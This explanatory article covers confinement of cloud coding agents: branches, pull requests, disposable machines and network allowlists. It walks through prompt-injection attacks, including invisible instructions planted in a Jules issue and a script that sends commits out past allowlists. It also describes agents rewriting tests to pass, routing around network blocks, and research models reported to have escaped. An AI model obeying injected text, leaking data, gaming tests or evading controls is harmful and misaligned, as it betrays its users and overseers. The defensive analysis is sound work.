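# Branch and pull-request confinement in cloud-hosted coding agents

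## Cloud coding agents and the path from task to merged code

A cloud coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task on a provider's remote machine instead of the user's own computer. The user describes the task in ordinary language. The agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and hands back its work, normally as a proposed change that somebody else has to accept. OpenAI, GitHub and Google all opened products of this kind to users in May 2025. By August, the developer Simon Willison (2025) had found several companies using the phrase "asynchronous coding agent" and thought it clear enough to be useful. "Asynchronous" means that the user can do other things while the agent works.

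A cloud coding agent runs commands it chooses itself, often with nobody watching, so providers and their customers limit what it can reach. It works on a temporary machine, under rules about network traffic and passwords. It usually puts its changes on a branch, which is separate from the version of the software that people use, and another person reviews them through a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. Products differ in which limits they apply. Google's Jules runs code on a machine with internet access, according to its *FAQ*, but OpenAI's Codex cloud has no internet access by default while the model is working. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent used to open a pull request for every task but can now leave a branch without one.

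### Repositories, branches and pull requests

The limits build on practices that programmers used long before coding agents existed. A team keeps its project in a repository, which holds the project's files and the full history of changes to them. Most teams manage that history with a program called Git. Each entry in the history, called a commit, records every file at one moment, along with an author, a date, a short message and a reference to the previous commit. Anyone with a full copy of the repository can follow these references back and restore an earlier state of the project.

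A branch is a separate line of changes that doesn't affect other lines until someone merges it. In Git, a branch is little more than a name attached to the newest commit in the line, so a developer can create one instantly and delete it without disturbing the rest. The default branch, often named main, is the main line of the repository, and teams usually release their software from it. Merging brings the commits of one branch into another. Git can do this automatically unless both branches changed the same passage, in which case it reports a conflict and somebody has to decide what the text should be.

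A code host such as GitHub usually stores the shared copy of the repository. A developer clones the repository (copies it to another machine), commits changes there and pushes the new commits back to the host. Nobody else sees the work until the developer pushes it, which is also when the host can check who is writing to which branch and refuse the push.

A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another. Its page shows the differences between the two branches line by line, and reviewers can comment on any line. The team can make pull requests compulsory through branch protection, the host's rules on who may change a branch and under what conditions.

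Code hosts also run workflows, which are automated jobs that start when a repository changes. One workflow might run the tests on every new pull request. Another might deploy the software to the company's live servers whenever the default branch changes, so that a merge can release new code to customers within minutes without anyone doing anything further.

### Upgrading a library

Nearly all software depends on libraries, packages of code that other people write and maintain. Upgrading them is dull and frequent work, and providers offer their agents for it. GitHub's *Application card*, which describes the intended uses and limits of its Copilot agents, lists dependency upgrades as a job for the cloud agent, and Google listed "version bumps" when it launched Jules.

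Suppose a web shop in New York uses a library to print dates on its invoices. The shop still runs version 2, but the maintainers have published version 3, which fixes a security flaw. Version 2 prints dates in the shop's local time, while version 3 uses Coordinated Universal Time unless the calling code names a time zone. One of the shop's tests checks that an order placed at nine in the evening on March 3 produces an invoice dated March 3. The test fails after the upgrade because it is two in the morning on March 4 in Coordinated Universal Time.

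A developer writes the request as an issue, which is an entry in the project's to-do list. For example, the request might be to upgrade the date library to version 3 and fix whatever breaks. The developer can then assign the issue to Copilot, though a comment on a pull request or a chat message can also start a task. From June 2025, a developer could hand an issue to Jules by adding the label "jules" to it.

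The provider starts a temporary machine and clones the repository onto it. In the setup phase, scripts install the software the project needs before the model does anything. In the agent phase that follows, the model reads files, runs commands and edits code. Here it changes the version number in the project's list of libraries, installs version 3 and runs the tests. It reads the error message, finds the line in the invoice code that prints the date, and adds the New York time zone to it. It runs the tests again and they pass.

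The agent commits its edits, pushes them to a branch that exists only for this task, and opens a pull request describing what it did. GitHub's Copilot agent also scans its new code for known kinds of vulnerability, passwords left in the text, and unsafe dependencies, and tries to fix any problems it finds before it hands the code over.

A second developer now reviews the pull request. The diff contains a new version number, one changed line of invoice code, and a generated file that records the exact version of every package. The reviewer knows that the shipping labels also print dates, which the tests do not cover, and asks about them in a comment. The agent pushes another commit to the same branch. The reviewer approves, someone merges the branch into main, and the deployment workflow puts the new version on the shop's servers.

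### Codex, Copilot, Jules and Cursor

Codex is OpenAI's family of coding tools. It includes an app, a command-line program and an extension for code editors, all of which can work on the user's own computer. Only Codex cloud is a cloud coding agent in the sense used here. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, each task runs in a container, a sealed-off environment on a machine that OpenAI manages, without access to the user's computer or to unrelated data. The setup phase has a network connection so that scripts can install packages. Before the agent phase begins, OpenAI removes the secrets that the customer configured for the environment, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems.

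GitHub's product was called Copilot coding agent until spring 2026, and much of the writing about it still uses that name. GitHub is unusual among these companies because it runs both the agent and the code host, so it can write the host's rules with its own agent in mind. Other providers depend on the access that a repository's owner grants them. A Jules user, for example, chooses in the GitHub settings which repositories Google's application can access.

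Copilot gained the ability to push a branch without opening a pull request around the same time it got its new name. Microsoft's training page *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* lists exactly one pull request per task as a known limitation, but this is no longer true of every task. A branch without a pull request has no review page and nobody is asked to review it, yet its code is on the host, where colleagues can copy it and workflows may run on it.

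Jules has the longest public history of the three and is the closest to ending. Google showed it as an experiment in December 2024 and opened it to everyone in May 2025, when Korevec (2025), in *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*, distinguished it from tools that only complete a programmer's code. Each task ran in a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others. According to Google's *Changelog* (2025), users at first pressed a button to publish the branch. On August 4, 2025, Google added a control beside it that opened a pull request into main, and from August 15 users could publish unfinished work at any point. When Jules left beta on August 6, users had publicly shared more than 140,000 code improvements, according to Google's *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone*.

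Google announced the closure of Jules, its coding agent, on October 29, 2026. Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026) reported that Google would wind Jules down gradually and use its technology and lessons in Antigravity, the agent-based development platform it launched in November 2025. The only specific final date comes from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Google закриває AI-агента Jules менш ніж за два роки після запуску*, which drew on Hale's *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* (2026) and reported that users can continue existing sessions until November 11, 2027, after which they can only read them. That date is best treated as provisional, because Google's statement, which 凤凰网's *推出不到两年，谷歌关闭AI编程智能体Jules* (2026) printed in Chinese translation, doesn't give one.

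The same Ukrainian report says departing users can download environment variables (settings that often hold passwords), setup scripts, full activity logs and the code changes from every session. Jules ran each task on a temporary machine but kept much of the data that passed through it.

Cursor, a company known mainly for its code editor, offers cloud agents that also work on a remote machine and push to a branch. A developer starts in the editor and can pass a task from a laptop to the remote machine and later take it back. In mid-2025, when Cursor still called them background agents, they had internet access and could run every terminal command without asking, according to its documentation. The branch and the pull request served the same purpose as in Codex cloud, but the remote machine was much less restricted.

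### Free to act where the work can be thrown away

An agent on a developer's own computer can do immediate damage, such as deleting a file, so the usual safeguard is to make it ask for permission first. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot asks before it modifies a file or runs a command. Codex, when it runs locally, asks before it edits files outside the project's folder or uses the network. Asking works poorly when someone hands over a task so they can do something else, because the agent would stop at its first question and wait.

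Cloud agents can act freely wherever their actions can be discarded, but someone else takes the step that affects other people. If the agent ruins the installation on its temporary machine, the provider deletes the machine. If the date repair is unusable, the team closes the pull request and deletes the branch, and the shop's customers are unaffected. Instead of approving dozens of small actions, the team makes one decision at the end, on a page that shows the whole result.

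GitHub has published its version of this reasoning in *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible*, which Dicki (2025), in *GitHub's AI Security Protocols*, covered in late November 2025. According to ZenML's *Agentic Security Principles for AI-Powered Development Tools* (2025), a summary of the post, GitHub had three concerns: leaks of data through agents with internet access, confusion over who is responsible for an action, and hidden or hostile instructions in what the agent reads. It adopted six rules in response:

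- Users can see all the context that the agent receives.
- A firewall restricts the agent's network access.
- The agent has limited access to sensitive information.
- The agent makes no irreversible change without human approval.
- Each action carries the identity of both the agent and the person who set it to work.
- The agent gathers context only from authorised users.

The rule on irreversible changes is the reason the agent opens a pull request. Another summary, enggist's *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents*, illustrates the rule with an agent that creates pull requests instead of committing directly. The agent does commit, but to its own branch, and a person decides whether to merge those commits into the default branch.

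Calling a merge "irreversible" is imprecise, because Git keeps the old commits and a developer can undo the merge with a new one. The consequences are harder to reverse, since if the shop merges a faulty date repair on Monday and notices on Thursday, three days of invoices have already gone out. A push to a separate branch can also do harm, depending on which workflows it triggers.

The rule also covers changes but not copying. If the agent sends the shop's customer list to an outside address, the repository doesn't change and the reviewer finds nothing in the pull request to reject. This is exfiltration, the transfer of private code, data or secrets to someone not entitled to them, and it can't be undone later. The firewall and the limit on sensitive information have to prevent it while the agent is running. The bargain therefore depends on restricting what sensitive information enters the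 temporary machine and what data can leave it. A provider that leaves the network open relies more heavily on keeping anything worth taking off the machine.

GitHub has gone further in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a related product that runs agents inside automated workflows. The agent has read-only access by default, and according to InfoQ (2026), all writes must go through a controlled output such as a pull request or a comment. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) summarizes the approach as "stage and vet all writes". Copilot cloud agent works under separate rules, but both designs keep the agent's changes separate before they reach everyone else's work.

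### Mistakes, injected instructions and overreach

An agent can cause harm by mistake. In the shop's case, it might notice that the failing test expects March 3, see that the new library gives March 4, and change the test to match. All tests would then pass, but every invoice for an order placed late in the evening would carry the next day's date. GitHub warns on its application card that generated code can look valid without being correct, and leaves the user responsible for checking it. This kind of error is visible in the pull request as an altered line in a test file, so an attentive reviewer has a fair chance of catching it, but a hurried reviewer who sees only that the tests passed probably won't.

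Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in material the agent reads, and the model wrongly treats that text as instructions. These systems are vulnerable because they combine the user's task with other contextual information into one prompt, as GitHub describes, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell the developer's request from a sentence that resembles one. In the upgrade task, the agent may well read the library's guide to version 3, which strangers wrote. A passage there could direct it to collect the project's configuration files and send them elsewhere. Google cautions Jules users that the model also works on the non-code files in a repository, so an ordinary text document can carry such a passage too.

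Providers filter out some untrusted instructions. According to Microsoft's training page, Copilot strips hidden characters, such as comments that a web page does not display, from a user's input before the agent receives it. This removes instructions a human reader could not have noticed, but not those in visible text. OpenAI tells Codex users to be careful about turning on network access or web search, because an agent may fetch and follow untrusted instructions. Human review also offers little protection against exfiltration, because the agent can leak a file and then deliver a flawless upgrade.

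An agent can also exceed its limits while trying to complete its task, with no attacker involved. Suppose the network rules block a site that distributes software the task requires. The agent should stop and report the problem, but it might instead look for another route to the site, use a password it finds on the machine, or disable the check blocking it. This behaviour is hard to screen for in advance because the agent is still pursuing the task the developer gave it. GitHub's engineers plan for it in Agentic Workflows by assuming that an agent will try to read and write what it should not, and will "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions". Under that assumption, a written instruction to stay on one branch offers little protection unless the host also rejects pushes to other branches.

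## Starting a task and running it on a disposable machine

### Who can start the agent

On most public repositories, anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue. If opening one also started an agent, a stranger could direct changes to the project and run up its owner's bill. Copilot cloud agent therefore responds only to people with write access, the permission to push changes to the repository. GitHub also withholds other people's comments from the model, in keeping with its rule that the agent gathers context only from authorised users.

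A gap remains because the person who starts a task often didn't write the text that describes it. Open-source maintainers spend much of their time on problems that users report. When a maintainer assigns such a report to Copilot, the user's description becomes part of the prompt, and the main check on it is the maintainer's reading of the issue page. GitHub's filter for hidden characters is meant to give the model roughly what the maintainer saw. But a test by the security company Trail of Bits, *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), found that in August 2025 the filter removed HTML comments but let through some other text that the issue page did not display.

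A Codex cloud task starts from the account of someone who has connected Codex to GitHub. Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Environments* lists three ways to start one: the Codex app, a mention of @codex on GitHub, and a terminal command. For Jules, adding a label to an issue was enough, and the best-documented test of hidden text in a cloud coding agent used this method.

### Rehberger's invisible instructions

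Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published a report a day on prompt injection in AI tools in August 2025. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, summarised the first half of the series, which covered Codex, Cursor, Copilot and Jules among others. The August 15 report, Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, described an issue whose visible text asked for one harmless comment in a program. The issue also contained a second request, written in invisible characters that a computer can still process, to add a new function and then compile and run the program.

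Rehberger asked Jules to look at the issue. Jules drew up a plan and, without waiting for approval, added the function and ran it. The function only printed a short message, but an attacker could have asked for a back door that gives an outsider secret access. Rehberger then tried the label. Jules copied the issue into the new task with the invisible characters intact, and its interface didn't display them either. The extra function appeared in Jules's proposed plan, so a user who opened the individual steps could have caught it. The attack didn't work every time, though Rehberger expected better models to follow such hidden text more often.

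On February 22, 2024, Rehberger reported to Google that Gemini, the family of models on which Jules ran, could take instructions from invisible characters. Google accepted the report as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. The models of the time were less capable, and Gemini models followed such instructions frequently only after Gemini 2.5 arrived in 2025. Rehberger reported the problem in Jules itself on May 26, 2025. As far as he could tell, the weakness was still there when Jules left beta that August. Google asked to see his write-ups in advance but had sent no update by the day of publication.

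There is no public sign that Google has fixed the weakness. Rehberger promised to update his post with any news, and in March 2026 it still reported no fix. According to Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini*, Google declined in October 2025 to fix the same kind of weakness in Gemini because it considered the problem social engineering (tricking people) rather than a security bug. That decision concerned the model, so Google could still have added a filter to Jules without announcing it.

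Jules is about to shut down. *Jules 要收攤，Git 裡的程式碼還不夠讓 agent 接手* (ryanvale, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese developer site, gives November 11, 2026 as the last day for finishing existing sessions and December 31, 2026 as the end of the service. The November 2027 date in the Ukrainian report is therefore probably an error. Closing Jules won't fix the weakness in Gemini, and any other agent built on a model with this weakness needs its own filter.

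### Hostile text in plain view

A filter can delete invisible characters without interpreting them, because legitimate bug reports rarely need them. Visible text is much harder to screen. For example, the guide to version 3 of the shop's date library might tell readers to run a conversion script from the maintainers' website before testing. If an attacker changed the guide to point to a different script, the instruction would still look like ordinary advice. A filter that removed every instruction of this kind would also remove the help the agent needs to finish the upgrade.

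The person who starts the task can't be expected to catch everything either. A bug report may include several hundred lines of error output, and few maintainers read all of it before assigning the issue.

The agent also reads much of its text after the task has begun, including error messages, documentation and the files in the repository. Rules about who may start a task don't help with that text. Codex looks for an AGENTS.md file, in which a team tells coding agents how to test and format the project, so anyone who gets a sentence merged into that file can influence later tasks. According to Google's changelog, Jules could search the web on its own for documentation and sample code from August 8, 2025.

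Willison doubts that users can avoid untrusted text altogether, given how they like to use these tools. Many of the companies in Rehberger's series had let the usual 90 or 120 days pass without a fix, and Willison suspected that in most of those cases a fix would have made the product much less useful. A team that uses a cloud agent has to expect that some hostile text will reach the model and the model will sometimes obey it. The consequences depend largely on the machine where the model's commands run.

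### From clone to deletion

OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes how Codex sets up a disposable machine. As of June 2026, Codex first creates a container from a standard image, a copy of an operating system with common programming languages already installed. It then copies the repository into the container at the branch or commit the user chose.

Products differ in what they copy from the developer's computer. Developers who hand Codex a task from a code editor can include edits that exist only on their computer. Claude Code on the web, a similar service from Anthropic, starts from a fresh clone. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, programs and settings that exist only on the user's machine don't carry over, so a team that wants the agent to have them must commit them to the repository.

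The setup phase comes next. For projects that use common package managers (programs that download and install libraries), Codex can install everything automatically, and a team can write a script for the rest. For the shop, this phase would install version 2 of the date library and whatever the tests require. People normally write setup scripts in advance, whereas the model chooses its commands in response to what it has just read, so OpenAI gives the scripts the secrets and network access that the model normally lacks.

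The setup phase and the agent phase are only partly separated. The setup script and the agent run in different terminal sessions, so temporary settings made by the script are gone when the agent starts. But both sessions use the same container, so files the script leaves on the disk are still there. Setup can also run code that nobody on the team wrote, because some packages run their own programs during installation.

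In the agent phase, the machine runs each command the model issues and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. When the agent finishes, Codex shows the agent's answer and a diff of the files it changed. The user can open a pull request or ask for further work. Copilot pushes its commits to a branch as part of the task. In both cases, only changes to the project's files come back.

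Because each attempt is separate, a user can also ask for several and discard most of them. The command-line version of Codex lets users request up to four solutions to the same cloud task.

GitHub destroys Copilot's environment when the session ends, so that no state carries over to the next one. If injected instructions led the agent to install a hostile program, destroying the environment also stops that program, though it may already have sent data out.

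### Containers and virtual machines

OpenAI runs Codex tasks in containers, and Google ran Jules in virtual machines. Containers on the same computer share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and hardware for every other program. Each container has its own files and list of running programs, and the kernel keeps programs in one container from reaching those in another. A virtual machine has its own kernel running on simulated hardware, and a program called a hypervisor divides the real hardware among the virtual machines.

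Hostile code can break out of a container only by exploiting a flaw in the shared kernel or a mistake in the provider's configuration. Breaking out of a virtual machine usually requires a flaw in the hypervisor, which exposes far fewer functions to attack than the kernel does. Virtual machines are therefore generally the stronger barrier, but they take longer to start and use more memory. Providers can combine the two by running containers inside virtual machines. OpenAI may well do this, since its price list offers Business customers "larger virtual machines" for cloud tasks, while its security documentation mentions only containers.

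Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub Actions, the service that also runs a repository's workflows and normally provides a fresh virtual machine for each job. Anthropic also gives each Claude Code session a fresh virtual machine. The difference between these designs may matter to a customer with unusually sensitive code. It didn't matter in Rehberger's test, because the agent could follow the hostile instructions without escaping the machine, simply by changing the code it was meant to return.

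### What outlasts the task

Installing the libraries of a large project can take many minutes, so providers save prepared machines and reuse them. Codex clones the default branch, runs the setup script and caches the resulting container state for up to 12 hours. A later task resumes from this cache, switches to the required branch and runs a maintenance script, if the team has written one, to update the libraries. Codex discards the cache when someone changes either script, the environment variables or the secrets. Users can also reset it manually.

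Codex saves this state after setup and before the model has done anything, so one agent's edits shouldn't reach the next task through the cache. Problems introduced during setup can still carry over. If the setup script installs a tampered library, a task that starts hours later may begin with the same library, even if its maintainers have since withdrawn it. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares the cache, so colleagues' tasks may begin with the library too.

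Jules gained a similar feature on August 5, 2025. If a user supplied a setup script, Google took a snapshot of the prepared environment and loaded it automatically for later tasks. Each task still ran in a new virtual machine, but the machine no longer started empty. Google advised users to take the same precautions with the machine as with any public or shared computer.

Session records can last much longer than the machine. Every Copilot commit links to the full session log. Jules's exports include prompts, plans and "memories" as well as logs. ryanvale warns teams against giving a new agent all the memories and chat records as instructions, because these records mix current project rules with outdated assumptions and temporary decisions. A hostile instruction from an old issue could also reach the new agent this way if nobody reads the export first.

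### What the machine protects

Running the agent on a disposable machine mainly protects the developer's own computer. A laptop typically holds other projects, private files and a browser logged in to email and the bank. An agent running there with full permissions can reach all of these, whether it has misunderstood a command or followed an injected one. None of them are on the provider's machine. This also gives other projects some protection, because the machine contains only the material for one task. Copilot, for instance, can access only the repository it is working in. If the shop keeps its payment system in a separate repository, a failed upgrade of the invoice code can't damage that system directly.

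This protection does not extend to merged code. Rehberger's unwanted function ran on Google's virtual machine and did not affect the researcher's computer. But it was also part of the code that Jules had prepared, so after a merge it would have run wherever the program ran.

An agent's code can do harm even before it is merged. According to OpenAI's manual, developers often want to apply a cloud task's changes on their own computer to test and finish them. When they run that code, it has the same access as any other program on the computer. A cautious developer would read the diff first or run the tests on another disposable machine.

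Isolation also doesn't show whether the code is any good. If the agent rewrites the shop's failing test instead of repairing the code, the test passes just as it would after a correct repair. The temporary machine may also differ from the shop's live servers in ways that hide a fault. It has no real orders, and its clock may be set to another time zone.

Providers have added separate checks for quality. From August 8, 2025, Jules passed each proposed change to what Google called a critic agent, which checked it for subtle bugs and missed edge cases before the task was complete. Such a critic might catch the rewritten test, but it could accept the change if the repository had no record that the shop dates its invoices in New York time.

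## Limits on network access while the agent works

Deleting the agent's machine after a task can't retrieve data the agent has already sent out, so providers separately restrict the machine's internet connection. By default, Codex cuts the connection after the setup phase, while Copilot lets the agent reach only sites on an allowlist. Both restrictions also prevent the agent from following instructions or downloading hostile programs from web pages it can't open.

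### Checking the destination and the method

A program uses HTTP, the web's common protocol, to send requests over the internet. Each request names a host, such as the registry from which a package manager downloads libraries, and the path to a file on that host. It also includes a method, which specifies the kind of action requested. GET asks for a file, while POST delivers data for the server to process. The body of a POST request can hold anything from a search term to a full copy of the source code.

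A firewall between the machine and the internet checks each request against its rules. According to GitHub, the allowlist for Copilot's firewall can contain domains and full web addresses. A domain entry also covers every subdomain, so a company that allows packages.contoso.corp also allows prod.packages.contoso.corp. An entry with a path covers only that folder on that host and everything below it. A company that keeps several projects' packages on one server can therefore allow access to only one project's folder.

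OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that users can also restrict Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which programs ordinarily use to fetch information. Codex then blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, the usual methods for sending, changing or removing data. This restriction applies in addition to the list of allowed sites, so Codex blocks both a GET request to an unlisted site and a POST request to a listed one.

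Request methods don't cleanly separate reading from writing. Git uses POST to download a repository over HTTP, so a library that the shop installs straight from a Git repository would fail to install under the reading-only rule. A GET request can also send data out.

Encryption hides a request's method and path from anything between the two ends of the connection, though it normally leaves the host's name visible. A firewall that filters by method or path therefore has to decrypt the request first. One common way is to send all traffic through a proxy, a program that decrypts each request and forwards only the permitted ones.

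A host's name points to a numeric address, which the name's owner can change at any time. When Codex runs on a user's own computer with its network filter on, it looks up each name and blocks those that lead to private addresses, such as those of machines inside a company. OpenAI warns that this reduces the risk of an address changing after the check but doesn't eliminate it. It advises anyone who expects such an attack to add a control at a lower level of the network.

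### Defaults in 2026

The four products start from very different settings, which their providers can change.

| Product | As of | Network access in the agent phase, by default | How customers can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | September 2026 | Off | Turn it on for an environment, with a list of sites and a limit on methods |
| Copilot cloud agent | August 2026 | Firewall on, with GitHub's own hosts and a recommended allowlist open | Add sites, drop the recommended list or turn off the firewall |
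| Jules | July 2026 | On | No restriction setting in Google's FAQ |
| Cursor cloud agents | April 2026 | On, for any site | Limit access to Cursor's default list plus chosen sites, or to chosen sites only |

Codex users have been able to turn on internet access during the agent phase since June 3, 2025. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, thought OpenAI was sensible to leave it off by default. OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of its documentation, shows the same default in September 2026.

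A Codex user who turns on network access can start with an empty allowlist, choose the ready-made "Common dependencies" list, or allow every site. The ready-made list had 71 domains when Willison described it and still had 71 in September 2026. Most of them distribute programming languages, libraries and operating systems. The list also includes github.com, google.com, microsoft.com and azure.com, whose owners offer many services besides downloads.

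Copilot's recommended allowlist is similar. It lets the agent reach sites that supply common operating systems, container images, libraries for a dozen or so programming languages, and browsers for automated testing. It also includes certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites. An administrator can remove this list, but the agent can still reach the hosts through which Copilot works with GitHub.

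Cursor's *Security & Network* says that its strictest mode also keeps a few connections open, to Cursor's own services and to code hosts. Cursor's documentation warns that an attacker could trick an agent that runs commands automatically into uploading code to a malicious website, and it refers readers to OpenAI's account of this risk. The two companies agree about the risk but choose opposite defaults. Cursor's default suits a developer who wants the first task to work without any configuration, but it leaves it to users to restrict access, and they may not have read the warning.

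Google leaves even more to the user with Jules. It tells users not to commit passwords or keys to the repository and to be careful with other people's packages and commands. Following this advice reduces what an injected instruction could make the agent steal, but it doesn't restrict where the agent could send the data.

### OpenAI's example of a leaking script

OpenAI's documentation describes an attack in which a user gives Codex the address of a GitHub issue and asks for a fix. The issue contains a report that a script produces an error and a request to run it and provide the output. The script sends the repository's latest commit to httpbin.org, a public site for testing web requests that stands in for the attacker's server. Running a script reported as broken is a normal way to start investigating a bug, so the agent has no obvious reason not to run it.

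OpenAI describes the leaked data as the last commit message. Willison calls it the most recent commit, which is more accurate because the command in the example also prints the lines the commit changed. In the shop's repository, those lines could contain the latest work on the invoice code.

With network access off, the script can't send anything out. The agent also can't open the issue's web page from its terminal, so the hostile text would have to reach it another way, perhaps by the user copying it into the task. The agent might then run the script, but the script's connection would fail with an error.

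With the "Common dependencies" list, the agent can read the issue because the list includes github.com. The script still fails because httpbin.org isn't listed, so Codex blocks the request whatever its HTTP method. This protection depends on the attacker choosing an unlisted site. OpenAI publishes the list, so an attacker can look for a listed site that would work as well.

If the user instead allows all sites but only the reading methods, Codex blocks the script because it uses POST. A script that used GET could still get through. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a program has to send a page's address to the site to load the page, and many sites log the addresses people request. An attacker who persuades a model to put private data into the address can read that data in the log. A commit message or a password easily fits into one address,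 but the code of a large program would take a great many requests. Restricting the method therefore hinders bulk copying much more than it protects a short secret.

With no limits on sites or HTTP methods, the script's request sends the commit to the site. The agent can then fix the bug and return a correct diff. Codex's work log would show the command, and OpenAI tells users to check that log as well as the code, but a user who finds the command can't undo the leak.

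The settings work best together. If "Common dependencies" is selected and only the reading methods are allowed, each setting blocks the original script. An attacker would instead have to find a site on the list that accepts data in a URL and lets the attacker read it. That is harder than setting up a server, but the variety of services on the list makes it far from impossible.

### Approved sites that pass data on

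An allowlist restricts where a request goes but not what it contains. Checking the content would be much harder, because the firewall would have to distinguish stolen code from code the agent has good reason to send, and an attacker could have the agent compress or encrypt the data to disguise it. An allowlist therefore prevents exfiltration only if no attacker can receive anything through the approved sites.

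Many sites that developers need fail this test because they exist to share files that the public uploads. Anyone can open a GitHub account, and most package registries let anyone publish a library. Willison warned in June 2025 that any of the 71 domains might offer a way to leak data.

The security company PromptArmor reported in *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) that Johann Rehberger, who found the invisible-text weakness in Jules, had also demonstrated a leak from Codex through azure.com, which is on OpenAI's list of allowed domains. Microsoft's cloud customers can run their own services under azure.com, so a request to an address there may reach a stranger's server. PromptArmor wrote in May 2026 that the attack still worked, and azure.com was still on the list that September.

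PromptArmor rates "Common dependencies" as a high risk and unrestricted access as a critical one. It rates even a list that the customer writes from scratch as a medium risk, because untrustworthy people may have accounts with a trustworthy company. In an earlier test of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office tasks, PromptArmor found that an injected instruction could send a user's files to an attacker's account with Anthropic, a destination the product would be expected to allow.

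An allowlist entry can also cover more than its author intended. Cursor's agents upload screenshots, videos and logs to a single Amazon storage host, and a team that restricts network access has to allow that host if it wants the uploads. Cursor warns against widening the entry to all of Amazon's storage in the same region. Any Amazon customer can rent storage there, so an agent under an attacker's influence could send code to the attacker's storage and the allowlist would permit it.

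Other approved sites forward requests. OpenAI points out that a link may start at a trusted site and redirect to an untrusted one, so checking only the first address isn't enough. A firewall that examines every request leaving the machine should catch an ordinary redirect, because the program has to send a second request to the new site. It can't catch an approved service that fetches the second site itself, as some translation tools and package mirrors do, because the agent's machine contacts only the approved service.

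OpenAI uses a narrower test when ChatGPT loads web pages. It keeps an index of public web addresses found by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT loads a page automatically if its exact address is in the index. Otherwise, it looks for another source or asks the user first. An address containing the shop's commit message would almost certainly not be in the index, even if the site were well known.

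This test would be awkward for a coding agent, which often needs addresses that no public index contains, such as those on a company's private package server. It also checks only the address for data, while a coding agent's commands can send data in the body of a request. For general use, it is more practical to allow a short list of sites that the team has examined and ban sites that are obviously suited to leaks. An example of OpenAI's own settings in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text.

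### Gaps in Copilot's firewall

GitHub states three limits of its firewall and advises customers not to treat it as a comprehensive security solution.

The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs terminal commands. When the agent runs the package manager to install version 3 of the date library, the firewall checks the download. It doesn't check requests from MCP servers, which connect the agent to external tools through the Model Context Protocol. A team might add an MCP server so that the agent can search the team's error reports or query a database. If the server can also send messages or open web pages, an injected instruction could make the agent use those functions, and the firewall wouldn't check the traffic.

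The firewall doesn't cover the team's own setup steps either, so any code a package runs during installation has unrestricted network access until setup ends.

The firewall also works only within the GitHub Actions environment where the agent runs, so it has no effect on the many MCP servers that run on other companies' computers. Before connecting one, a team has to find out what data the agent can give it and where its operator might send that data.

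GitHub adds that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall, even for the processes it is supposed to cover, but doesn't estimate how likely this is. This risk is a good reason to keep valuable keys off the machine, so that an agent with an open connection has less to send.

In 2026, OpenAI's research models got past network limits in the company's internal environments. In July, models in a security evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. The day before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, it described a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped and posted to GitHub. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the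 training of its most capable models after a further failure in September. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes these research settings from customers' use of its released models.

OpenAI described its changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break through the barriers. If a research model reaches the internet anyway, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work, and OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI did not claim that the new environments were impossible to breach.

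When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that made the request. A reviewer who saw httpbin.org in the warning on a pull request for an invoice bug would have good reason to investigate. Only blocked requests trigger the warning, so a leak through an approved site wouldn't appear there.

### Blocked installations and looser rules

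Network limits can stop an agent from finishing ordinary work. In the shop's library upgrade, when Codex runs with network access off, setup installs version 2, the version the repository lists. The agent then changes the listed version to 3, but the package manager can't download it. The agent can still edit the invoice code, but it can't test its edits against version 3. A developer can avoid this by having the setup script download version 3 as well, provided that someone knows before the task starts which packages it will need.

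Several early Codex users reported in *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the agent couldn't download a project's packages and therefore couldn't run its tests. One got the installation to finish by telling the package manager to skip the programs that packages run while they install. Another told the agent to record any new packages in an installation script, which a person then had to copy into the Codex settings. A later reply announced that users could now configure network access.

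In *Randomly blocked Internet Access in Codex despite unrestricted-Access Setting*, a user liked to let Codex decide which Python packages a feature required. Since nobody could list the packages in advance, the user allowed access to every site. Some installations still failed, and Codex suggested allowing pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org. The "Common dependencies" preset already covers both domains, so opening the rest of the internet exposed the repository to far more risk than those installations required.

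Loosening the rules doesn't necessarily solve the problem, either. In *Codex internet access not working*, a user had turned access on, but their tests still couldn't reach an outside service. Another user explained that the program had to send its requests through Codex's proxy. A developer who doesn't know about the proxy could easily conclude that the list of allowed sites is too short and add more without fixing the error. These threads show what people try when Codex tasks fail in this way, but not how often it happens, because they come from people who had trouble.

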